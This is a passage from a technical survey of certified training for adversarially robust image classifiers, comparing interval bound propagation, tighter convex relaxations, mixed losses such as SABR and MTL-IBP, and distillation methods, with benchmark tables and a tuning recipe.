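Jovanović and colleagues trained networks with each of five relaxations and verified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They tested at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and at 8/255 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They kept β = 1 in CROWN-IBP, so it never shifted to IBP margins. Each relaxation's precision score is the area under its curve of certified accuracy against ε on one ordinarily trained MNIST network, so a higher score means tighter bounds.

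| | IBP | hBox | CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | Wong relaxation | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision score | 0.73 | 1.76 | 2.15 | 3.00 | 3.36 |
| Continuous | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Sensitivity | low | low | high | high | high |
| MNIST, fully connected | 74.0% | 57.0% | 70.5% | 64.2% | 57.3% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 86.8% | 83.7% | 75.4% | 69.8% | 70.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 40.4% | 39.6% | 41.1% | 35.0% | 30.2% |
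| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 52.0% | 47.1% | 40.0% | 34.0% | 31.5% |
| SVHN, convolutional | 28.9% | 23.6% | 27.5% | 24.5% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 29.0% | 20.0% | 24.3% | 22.8% | out of memory |

IBP has the highest certified accuracy in five of the six tests and is the only relaxation that is both continuous and insensitive. But these two properties don't predict how the other relaxations rank. CROWN-IBP is both discontinuous and sensitive, yet it is the best of the tighter relaxations in four tests. Since every tighter relaxation is discontinuous, sensitive, or both, the table can't rule out another cause that they share.

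Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the relaxations by systematically combining different bounding lines, but each change that fixed one problem caused another. Keeping CROWN's lower slope at 1, for example, removes the jump caused by switching slopes but creates a new one where a neuron becomes inactive. None of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

In their most direct test of continuity, they deliberately loosened IBP's bounds. In one version, they widened each interval by ω on both sides before every ReLU. In the others, the extra width varied between 0 and ω, jumping F times per unit change in the bound. These versions are tighter than the constant-width one but discontinuous. The table gives the mean certified accuracy over four runs on MNIST.

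| ω | No jumps | F = 1 | F = 10 | F = 100 | F = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 80.8% | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 32.7% | 20.1% | 11.3% |

A few jumps do no harm if the bounds are also tighter. Many large jumps ruin training, and the resulting 11.3% is again the score of a network that predicts "one" for every image. This is better evidence that jumps can cause failure than the comparison of relaxations, because the versions with jumps are about equally tight. However, between jumps the widened bound changes 1 + ωF times as fast as the original. At ω = 1 and F = 1,000, this makes the gradient about 1,000 times too steep at every ReLU, so steep gradients may do as much damage as the jumps.

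### How smooth the loss is during training

*Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee et al., 2021) tracked the loss during training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Early in the ramp-up, the Wong relaxation and CROWN-IBP with β = 1 had lower losses than IBP, but their losses varied much more along the direction of each gradient step, and their gradients often changed direction sharply from one step to the next. By the end, IBP had the lowest loss of the three.

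Their theory traces this to the linear function a · x′ + c that a linear relaxation uses to bound each margin. The more strongly the coefficients a depend on the weights, the more the loss gradient can change in one step. IBP corresponds to using horizontal lines, so its coefficients are all zero and add nothing to this change. The theorem assumes that c changes smoothly with the weights. Jovanović and colleagues object that CROWN, CROWN-IBP and hBox violate the smoothness assumptions because their bounds can jump as the weights change.

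Lee and colleagues then designed a relaxation meant to be both tight and smooth. It works like CROWN-IBP but chooses the lower slope of each unstable ReLU differently. The slope starts at a random value between 0 and 1, and one gradient step then pushes it to 0 or 1, in the direction that tightens the loss. Most slopes end at 0, which makes the loss smoother. Setting every slope to 0 also gave a smooth loss, but the looser bounds led to worse results.

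The table gives each method's verified error, computed with that method's own bound. The CIFAR-10 results are for the shallower of the two networks tested.

| Test | IBP | CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | Wong relaxation | Optimized slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 3.52% | 2.10% | 3.19% | 2.36% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 10.45% | 16.28% | 47.85% | 9.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 55.39% | 50.15% | 48.50% | 49.42% |
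| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 70.95% | 75.37% | 73.02% | 69.70% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 78.26% | 84.42% | 82.07% | 77.87% |

The tighter relaxations do better than IBP at small ε and worse at large ε. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the ramp-up of ε during training. Training with a tight relaxation quickly reaches weights that are good for a small ε, but the rough loss then keeps the optimizer from moving far enough as ε grows. Optimizing the relaxation's slopes gave the best result at larger ε and nearly the best at smaller ε.

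Lee and colleagues also argue that shifting from CROWN-IBP to IBP margins during the ramp-up helps because it gradually brings in a smoother loss, whereas Zhang and colleagues credited tight early bounds with giving IBP a good starting point. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verified error is 66.94% with the shift and 73.34% without it. Lee and colleagues' own method reached a verified error of 68.44% on the deeper network, 1.5 points worse than CROWN-IBP with the shift, but its standard accuracy was 3.2 points higher.

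### Smoothing the loss

If tight relaxations train worse because their loss is rough, smoothing the loss should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over weights drawn from a normal distribution around them. They proved that the averaged loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable unless the original loss grows extremely fast, and that averaging makes local minima shallower.

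In the one-neuron example, averaging with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes CROWN's bound from 1 to 0.85 at w = −0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.27 at w = 0.1. This turns the drop into a slope, so the gradient of the averaged bound at w = 0.1 now points back towards negative w, where the bound is better. The standard deviation has to suit the network, since too little noise leaves the bad minima in place and too much flattens the loss until it has no useful slope.

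The average can't be computed exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate it in two ways. One is policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE), which needs no gradients. It draws random changes to the weights, computes the loss with each change added and subtracted, and combines the changes according to how much they lowered the loss. The table gives the certified accuracy of a three-layer network with 5,000 to 7,000 weights, always verified with MN-BaB. The PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks.

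| Test | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

IBP outperforms CROWN in all four tests when both are trained with ordinary gradients, and the ranking reverses in all four with PGPE. This is the strongest evidence that the ranking depends on the optimizer. But part of the reversal comes from IBP getting worse, because PGPE is a weak optimizer. With 256 loss evaluations per step, it explores only 128 directions in a space of thousands of weights. Compared with IBP trained with ordinary gradients, CROWN trained with PGPE is 0.3 and 1.3 points better at the small radii and 3.0 and 3.5 points worse at the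 large ones.

PGPE also takes a great deal of compute. On MNIST, training this tiny network with 256 evaluations per step took 304 GPU hours. Using 1,024 evaluations took 1,192 GPU hours and improved certified accuracy by 0.3 points. Some runs lasted more than a week on eight GPUs.

The faster estimate, randomized gradient smoothing (RGS), averages the ordinary gradients at a few randomly shifted copies of the weights. Balauca and colleagues used two copies, so RGS needed only twice the compute of CROWN training and was up to 40 times faster than PGPE. This let them train five-layer networks with 166,000 to 1.2 million weights. The last column of the table shows the best result among methods that combine IBP with adversarial training, on the same network and with the same verifier.

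| Test | IBP | CROWN | CROWN with RGS | Best IBP hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 95.82% | 95.95% | 97.15% | 96.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.16% | 54.91% | 53.81% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 13.92% | not reported | 19.73% | 18.07% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 87.71% | not reported | 87.04% | 88.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 29.12% | not reported | 25.25% | 29.62% |

At the small radii, CROWN with RGS beat every other method on the same network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN with ordinary gradients was already 7.8 points ahead of IBP, and RGS added 1.8. With a precise verifier and a small ε, the tighter relaxation was better even without smoothing.

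It is also unclear which problem RGS fixes. In the one-neuron example, the gradient of CROWN's bound is 0 on one side of the jump and 1 on the other. Averaging such gradients gives a value between 0 and 1, never the negative slope needed to move back across the jump. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS doesn't recover the gradient of the smoothed loss when the original loss is discontinuous. So its gains probably come from averaging out the roughness between jumps, or from the noise on the weights acting as a regularizer.

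The other limit is network size. A wider five-layer network with 1.25 million weights reached 59.34% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 56.36% for the hybrid method MTL-IBP on the same architecture. But the standard CNN-7 has 17 million weights, and the best hybrids certify more than 63% with it. Calculating CROWN bounds for CNN-7 at every training step required too much computation even before the work was doubled.

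This is one reason why the leading methods still build on IBP. In 2026, De Palma still attributes the success of the loosest relaxations to their relative smoothness and continuity. Researchers in control, however, do train directly on tighter bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes splitting a region of inputs whenever its bound is too loose, then training on the smaller regions. On a quadrotor task, this gave a network that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Splitting is practical for control networks because they usually have few inputs, but it is impractical for the 3,072-dimensional box around a CIFAR-10 image.

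### What theory guarantees about IBP training

A smooth loss can still have bad minima, so smoothness alone doesn't guarantee that IBP training succeeds. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proof that it can succeed, for a two-class network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and binary cross-entropy loss. The initial first-layer weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution. The output weights are random signs divided by √m and stay fixed. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

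The proof also requires that every input coordinate lies between ε and 1, that no image is too close to zero, and that no allowed changes can turn two training images into multiples of each other. If ε is small enough and m is large enough, then with high probability IBP certifies every training image by the end of training, so the IBP bounds agree with the network's true robustness on the training set.

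A training step that raises the margin bound for one of the n training images also changes the bounds for the others. The proof uses an n by n matrix to record the strength of these effects. If the matrix's smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive value, the loss falls exponentially. The matrix changes mainly when neurons switch on or off. In a wide network, each neuron's weights move only a little, so few neurons switch and the matrix stays close to its initial state.

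Widening the network helps less in IBP training than in ordinary training. The matrix stays stable for a time that grows like √m, where m is the number of neurons. But the neurons' interval widths add up without cancelling, so the proof's upper bound on the initial IBP loss grows like ε√m, and the time the proof needs to reduce this loss grows equally fast. Widening the network therefore completes the proof only if ε is below a fixed limit, whereas in ordinary training (ε = 0) enough width is always sufficient.

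The limit is far below any practical radius. Among other factors, it shrinks as 1/(d^2.5 · n³), where d is the number of input coordinates and n is the number of training examples. For 10,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels each, the denominator is about 2 × 10¹⁹. The required width is also unrealistic, since it grows like n⁸ even at ε = 0. The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks, batch normalization or the ramp-up.

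Wang and colleagues tested the prediction about width by training such networks to tell twos from fives on MNIST, with ε fixed throughout. At ε = 0.04, the training error was still far from zero with 80,000 hidden neurons. At larger ε, training stalled near 50% error, which is no better than guessing. In practice, training avoids this by ramping up ε. The theorem also doesn't cover tighter relaxations, so it can't show that IBP is easier to optimize than they are.

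### Do the two explanations compete?

Adaptation of the weights explains why loose bounds do little harm by the end of training, and the shape of the loss explains why tighter bounds help less than expected. The reversal under PGPE is hard to explain by adaptation alone, because only the optimizer and the starting weights changed, not the relaxations or the verifier.

The shape of the loss isn't a sufficient explanation either. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CROWN with RGS was 3.9 points behind IBP. When Balauca and colleagues started it from IBP-trained weights, it reached 29.25%, just above the 29.12% of those initial weights. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, starting from IBP-trained weights gave 88.69%, which matches the best hybrid. The researchers suspect that a large ε leaves many more neurons unstable, so the network needs stronger regularization than CROWN provides, such as that from IBP training,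 before a verifier can prove anything about it.

This seems to conflict with the view of Zhang and colleagues that linear relaxations regularize too much. Both can be true, because small weights limit what a network can fit but don't remove cancelling paths. A linear relaxation can therefore keep the weights small without making the network easy to verify. Balauca and colleagues note that a stronger ℓ1 penalty, which also shrinks the weights, doesn't replace the regularization from IBP.

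The radius ε is the best indicator of which explanation matters more. At small ε, tighter relaxations can already outperform IBP, and a better optimizer increases their advantage. At large ε, the pressure towards networks that are easy to verify seems to matter more, although the evidence comes from networks much smaller than CNN-7.

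## Choosing a loss, tuning it and comparing results

Plain IBP training pushes networks towards tight intervals, which lowers their standard accuracy. Most new methods since 2022 reduce this pressure by using interval bounds only in part, and they leave more of the proof to a branch-and-bound verifier.

### Losses between an attack and the full box

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) introduced SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions) in *Certified Training*. SABR runs a PGD attack on the training image, then places a small box of radius λε around the attacked point, shifting it inward if it would extend outside the original box of radius ε around the image. IBP propagates only the small box, and the training loss is the cross-entropy computed from the resulting margin bounds. λ ranges from 0 (adversarial training) to 1 (plain IBP).

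For network A from the worked example, at ε = 0.5, the attack moves x₂ to −0.5, where the margin is smallest. The gradient for x₁ is zero, so x₁ keeps its starting value, for example 1. With λ = 0.2, the small box has radius 0.1 and its center shifts to x₂ = −0.4. The margin at that center is 0.7 and the IBP radius is 0.4, which gives a lower bound of 0.3. IBP on the full box gives a lower bound of −0.5, and the true minimum margin is 0.5.

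Shrinking the box often narrows the output bounds more than proportionally. A ReLU whose input interval is centered at −1 always outputs 0 when the interval's radius is 0.5, but its output ranges from 0 to 1 when the radius is 2. Trained networks have more inactive than active neurons, and Müller and colleagues prove that in this case the average output radius of a ReLU grows faster than its input radius.

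MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, keeps the full box but gives it less weight:

training loss = α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (attack loss)

The attack loss is the cross-entropy at the point that PGD finds. In network A the attack loss is 0.47 and the IBP loss is 0.97, so the MTL-IBP loss at α = 0.2 is 0.57. CC-IBP averages the margins instead of the losses. Here the averaged margin is 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · (−0.5) = 0.3, so the CC-IBP loss is 0.55. Because cross-entropy is convex, the CC-IBP loss is never higher than the MTL-IBP loss at the same α. Exp-IBP combines the two losses by multiplication. TAPS splits the network, using IBP for the first layers and an attack for the rest. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

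None of these losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a verifier has to prove robustness after training. In the earlier example, PGD finds a margin of 1.2, the true minimum is 0.5 and the IBP lower bound is −0.8. The MTL-IBP loss at α = 0.01 is then 0.27, below the true worst-case loss of 0.47. The SABR loss can also be too low, because the small box may miss the worst point.

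The weights differ greatly between radii. On CIFAR-10, De Palma trains MTL-IBP with α = 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, and SABR with λ = 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255. At the small radius, these methods are close to adversarial training with a small IBP component. That component still matters when the intervals are wide, since an IBP loss of 250 with a weight of 0.004 adds 1 to the training loss. At 2/255 the attack also searches a box 2.1 times as wide as the one the verifier checks, which further emphasizes the attack.

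Mixed losses can also help when resistance to attacks is the only goal. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* reports that Exp-IBP can prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. The paper also introduces ForwAbs, a substitute for the IBP loss that requires less computation, adding only one network evaluation.

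### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network, which is more accurate but hard to verify, as a teacher for a student of the same architecture.

De Palma's CC-Dist adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss that compares the features of the student and teacher networks, which are the values that enter the last layer. For each student feature, CC-Dist averages the value under attack with each of the two IBP limits, using the same α as the loss. If the attacked value is 1, the limits are 0 and 4 and α is 0.5, the averaged interval runs from 0.5 to 2.5. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value on the unchanged image to the farther end of this interval. If the teacher's value is 2, the penalty is 1.5² = 2.25.

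The table gives means over six runs. The verifier was OVAL, a branch-and-bound program, with at most 600 seconds per image.

| Test | Standard accuracy, CC-IBP | Standard accuracy, CC-Dist | Certified accuracy, CC-IBP | Certified accuracy, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
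| ImageNet at 64 by 64, ε = 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

The teacher raises standard accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points and certified accuracy by about 1 point or less. At 8/255, the gain in certified accuracy is within the variation between runs.

Melis and colleagues use the teacher only in the attack term, not in the bounds. Their method, AD-CERT, has the form of MTL-IBP but replaces the attack loss with a measure of how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the unchanged image. The ordinary attack loss keeps falling however large the true class's margins become, whereas distillation sets a finite target for them. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the target margin between them is log 6, or about 1.8.

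Melis and colleagues also trained both methods with the same teacher, code and verifier. AD-CERT certified 65.20% of the CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, and CC-Dist certified 59.80%. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT certified 27.68% and CC-Dist 23.57%. CC-Dist had higher standard accuracy on both datasets, by 1.8 and 2.4 points. However, both methods used settings chosen for AD-CERT. With De Palma's own teachers, CC-Dist certified 64.60% on CIFAR-10 and 27.88% on TinyImageNet in the runs that De Palma compares with earlier work, so most of the gap may come from tuning.

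The teacher has to be robust, and the student has to learn from it on attacked images. When Melis and colleagues removed the IBP term and matched the two networks on unchanged images only, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was more than 41 points below the teacher's. When they trained the student to match its outputs on attacked images to the teacher's on unchanged ones, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.2 points above the teacher's at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and 0.8 points below it at 8/255.

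### Tuning the old methods as carefully as the new

Researchers who introduce a method usually tune it themselves but copy the results for competing methods from earlier papers, which may have used a different verifier, a shorter training schedule or less tuning. For the CTBENCH benchmark, Mao and colleagues trained all the methods in one code base with the same network and initialization, tuned each one by grid search, and evaluated them with the same verifier. They found that networks trained with published settings often overfitted, so they raised the ℓ1 penalty on the weights until training and validation performance roughly matched.

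The table shows how this changed the comparison. The last two columns show by how much the best of SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP beats plain IBP in certified accuracy.

| Test | IBP, earlier papers | IBP, CTBENCH | Lead, earlier papers | Lead, CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 97.95% | 98.26% | 0.44 points | 0.26 points |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.80% | 0.52 points | 0.15 points |
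| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 52.85% | 55.99% | 10.39 points | 8.42 points |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.28% | 0.47 points | 0.13 points |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 17.87% | 19.82% | 8.22 points | 7.91 points |

The lead shrinks in every test and matters only at the small radii on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, where it shrinks very little. At 8/255, the difference is larger in standard accuracy, with MTL-IBP classifying 54.28% of unchanged images correctly and IBP 48.51%.

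CTBENCH mostly favored settings with high certified accuracy, which lowered the standard accuracy (accuracy on unchanged images) it reported for some methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 1.2 points higher than in its original paper, but its standard accuracy was 1.3 points lower. Which result is better depends on which measure the user needs.

### Comparing whole curves

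Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare methods by their Pareto fronts. A Pareto front contains the networks for which no other network is at least as good on both standard and certified accuracy and better on one. Moving along the front trades one kind of accuracy for the other.

To find the fronts, they used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. Each method got 300 training runs per test, in three searches of 100. Running a complete verifier on every network would have taken too long, so during the search they counted the images that IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN could certify. They then removed near-duplicates from the resulting front and ran α,β-CROWN only on the remaining networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

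The table shows the two ends of each front. Each cell gives standard and then certified accuracy.

| Test | Method | Highest standard accuracy | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | IBP | 75.26%, 54.29% | 69.18%, 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49%, 54.13% | 76.33%, 60.94% |
| | SABR | 83.10%, 60.03% | 79.90%, 64.49% |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54%, 62.82% | 79.10%, 64.61% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | IBP | 62.20%, 28.33% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
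| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43%, 28.72% | 49.73%, 34.78% |
| | SABR | 59.12%, 28.68% | 54.93%, 34.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82%, 32.55% | 51.87%, 35.74% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | IBP | 34.24%, 20.79% | 31.92%, 21.82% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38%, 20.71% | 30.82%, 22.20% |
| | SABR | 42.27%, 23.13% | 40.61%, 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80%, 30.45% | 39.75%, 30.67% |

At the small radii, SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly ahead. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the SABR network with the highest standard accuracy beats the best IBP network by 14 points in standard accuracy and four points in certified accuracy. SABR does best when standard accuracy is the priority, and MTL-IBP does best when certified accuracy is.

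At 8/255, the four methods are within one point of each other in certified accuracy, and all contribute networks to the combined front. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. But their search allowed α and λ only up to 0.5, and the SABR network with the highest certified accuracy is at that limit. De Palma's λ of 0.7 suggests that a wider range might have helped SABR a little.

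Even the CTBENCH grid search missed much better settings. On TinyImageNet, SABR's certified accuracy was 20.96% in CTBENCH and 28.86% in the 2026 study, which also raised its standard accuracy by ten points. Differences between the two code bases probably don't explain these gains, because when Kaulen and colleagues retrained published CIFAR-10 configurations in their own code, the standard accuracy of IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP was within about a point of the published values.

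All these figures are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the settings on the test images, as is common in this field. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. At 2/255, every front was worse than the one tuned on the test set. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop. The search also favored lucky runs, because it trained each configuration only once. Over three repeats the standard deviation was at most half a point, and Kaulen and colleagues treat smaller differences as noise.

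CTRAIN, a public library developed at RWTH Aachen University, includes the training methods and builds on auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN. Its PyPI page lists notebooks for training, evaluation and hyperparameter search. Trained models can be downloaded from *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* on Hugging Face.

### Which settings matter, and in which direction

Kaulen and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the predicted results each setting explains. The method's own weight (α, λ or κ) mattered in nearly every test, and the scaling of ε in training and in the attack often did too. The table lists the direction of each effect and the values used in the 35 configurations they print for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

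| Setting | Effect of raising it | Values in the printed configurations |
|---|---|---|
| α in MTL-IBP, λ in SABR | Lowers standard accuracy; certified accuracy rises, then falls | 0.001 to 0.03 at 1/255 and 2/255; 0.2 to 0.5 at 8/255 |
| Final κ in IBP | Raises standard accuracy, lowers certified accuracy | 0.2 to 0.9 at 2/255; 0.5 to 0.7 at 8/255; about 0.9 on TinyImageNet |
| Training ε, as a multiple of the test ε | Raises certified accuracy, lowers standard accuracy | 1 to 1.8 |
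| Attack ε, as a multiple of the training ε | Shifts the emphasis towards the attack loss | 1.8 to 2.9 at small radii; 1 for MTL-IBP at 8/255 |
| Ramp-up length | Steadies training; helped SABR on CIFAR-10 but hurt it on TinyImageNet | 54 to 108 of 160 epochs at 2/255; 102 to 163 of 260 at 8/255 |
| Weight of the ramp-up penalties | Narrows early intervals; a low weight suited CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet | 0 to 0.9 |
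| ℓ1 penalty | Reduces overfitting; too much causes underfitting | Up to 5 × 10⁻⁶ at 2/255; below 7 × 10⁻⁷ at 8/255 |
| Learning rate | No consistent direction | 0.0005 to 0.007 on CIFAR-10 |

The search set the final κ as a fraction of the starting κ, and the table gives the final κ as the product of the two. For plain IBP at 2/255, the final κ falls from 0.89 to 0.51 to 0.18 across the three printed configurations. Standard accuracy also falls, from 75.26% to 71.40% to 69.18%, while certified accuracy rises by less than two points. Other settings also change between these runs, but the direction matches the earlier experiments on κ.

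The ℓ1 penalty in De Palma's settings also varies with the perturbation radius, from 3 × 10⁻⁶ at 2/255 to at most 10⁻⁷ at 8/255. This may be because the IBP term already regularizes strongly at the larger radius, leaving less overfitting to correct.

The learning rates are high partly because Kaulen and colleagues used batches of 512 images instead of the usual 128. Only seven of the 35 printed configurations use Adam, the standard optimizer in earlier work. The others use the Adam variants RAdam or AdamW.

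A full search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 96 hours for plain IBP and 237 hours for MTL-IBP on current data-center graphics cards. Verifying the networks on the MTL-IBP front took another 1,311 hours. Cutting the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours and left the CIFAR-10 fronts almost unchanged. Cutting the number of training runs worsened the fronts more.

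Sweeping only α gives most of the benefit of a full search with less compute. Kaulen and colleagues trained MTL-IBP with 20 values of α, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁶ to 1, and kept the original paper's other settings. The full search was only competitive with this sweep at 8/255, but it found some better networks at 2/255. The sweep depends on having a good configuration to start from.

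### Current results

The table lists strong results for each test as of late 2026. The AD-CERT rows come from Melis and colleagues, the CC-Dist rows from De Palma, and the rows for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP from Kaulen and colleagues. Both distillation papers include SortNet for comparison, a network whose design limits how fast its output can change with the input.

| Test | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier |
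|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% | α,β-CROWN |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | IBP | 98.52% | 94.00% | α,β-CROWN, 300 s |
| | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% | α,β-CROWN |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | α,β-CROWN |
| | MTL-IBP | 79.10% | 64.61% | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
| | CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | OVAL, 600 s |
| | SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
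| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | Bound built into the architecture |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | α,β-CROWN |
| | MTL-IBP | 51.87% | 35.74% | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
| | CC-Dist | 55.13% | 35.52% | OVAL, 600 s |
| | IBP | 50.98% | 35.35% | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.75% | 30.67% | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
| | SABR | 40.61% | 28.86% | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
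| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% | α,β-CROWN |
| | CC-Dist | 43.78% | 27.88% | OVAL, 600 s |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64, ε = 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.17% | 13.96% | OVAL, 600 s |

Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT as the best ReLU method in all five of their tests, but their comparison doesn't include the 2026 search. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP with searched settings certifies 2.5 points more than AD-CERT. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, plain IBP from 2018, with the 2021 additions and good settings, matches AD-CERT. The searched networks had no teacher, and neither distillation paper searched its settings as widely, so combining distillation with a wide search is an obvious next experiment.

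The ranking of ReLU networks at 8/255 is uncertain because their certified accuracies, from 35.35% to 35.84%, differ by less than half a point, while the 95% confidence interval De Palma reports for the mean of six CC-IBP runs is about 0.8 points wide.

The choice of verifier can reverse the ranking of training methods. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and checked them with incomplete verifiers up to CROWN, without branch and bound. Certified accuracy was 53.97% for CROWN-IBP, 53.21% for IBP, 50.09% for MTL-IBP and 46.29% for SABR. With complete verifiers, the original papers report 63.24% for MTL-IBP and 62.84% for SABR. At this radius, MTL-IBP and SABR do better only if the user has enough compute for branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues argue that research should aim for networks that take little compute to verify.

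### An order of decisions for a new run

1. Fix ε and decide how the proofs will be computed in use. De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow to check each input in real time. If that is the requirement, train with plain IBP or CROWN-IBP and judge the network with IBP or CROWN.
2. Choose the loss by radius. At small ε with a complete verifier, start with MTL-IBP if certified accuracy matters most and with SABR if standard accuracy does. At radii like 8/255 on CIFAR-10, start with plain IBP, which takes the least computation and is hard to beat by much. If ReLU isn't a requirement, consider SortNet there.
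3. Copy a published configuration for the most similar test. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 that means the CNN-7 recipe of Shi and colleagues on its 160-epoch schedule, with a published value of α or λ.
4. Set aside some training images for tuning, and leave the test set alone until the end.
5. Train one network and check it against the symptoms below before tuning anything.
6. Sweep the method's own weight on a logarithmic scale with everything else fixed. This also shows how much standard accuracy each point of certified accuracy takes.
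7. Adjust the ℓ1 penalty until training and validation results roughly agree. Then try a larger training ε and a different ramp-up length.
8. Add a teacher if an adversarially trained network of the same design is available or easy to train. CC-Dist reuses most of the settings of CC-IBP.
9. Retrain the chosen configuration with at least three random seeds, run the complete verifier on the test set, and report the verifier and its time limit with both accuracies.

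In steps 6 and 7, the fast, incomplete verifiers are reliable for ranking configurations only at large radii. Kaulen and colleagues ranked the networks on each front with incomplete verifiers and with α,β-CROWN, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.98 at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255. At small radii, a complete verifier with a limit of 100 seconds on a sample of the validation images is a better guide.

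### Symptoms and first remedies

The share of images that the verifier leaves undecided can help in tuning the strength of the IBP term. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in CTBENCH, this share was only 0.1% for plain IBP, compared with 3.3% for MTL-IBP. The verifier decided almost every image for the IBP network, but the network was not very accurate, so a weaker IBP term could help. If the share is much larger than MTL-IBP's, the IBP term should be stronger.

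| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stuck at the share of the most common class | Collapse to a constant output | Lengthen the ramp-up |
| Loss diverges early in the ramp-up | Loose early bounds | Start with a higher κ, or use CROWN-IBP margins early on |
| Hidden intervals keep widening | Unsuitable initial weights or missing normalization | Use IBP initialization and batch normalization in every hidden layer |
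| Almost all neurons inactive | Dead neurons | Turn on the balance penalty |
| Certified accuracy much higher on training than on validation images | Overfitting | Raise the ℓ1 penalty, then the training ε |
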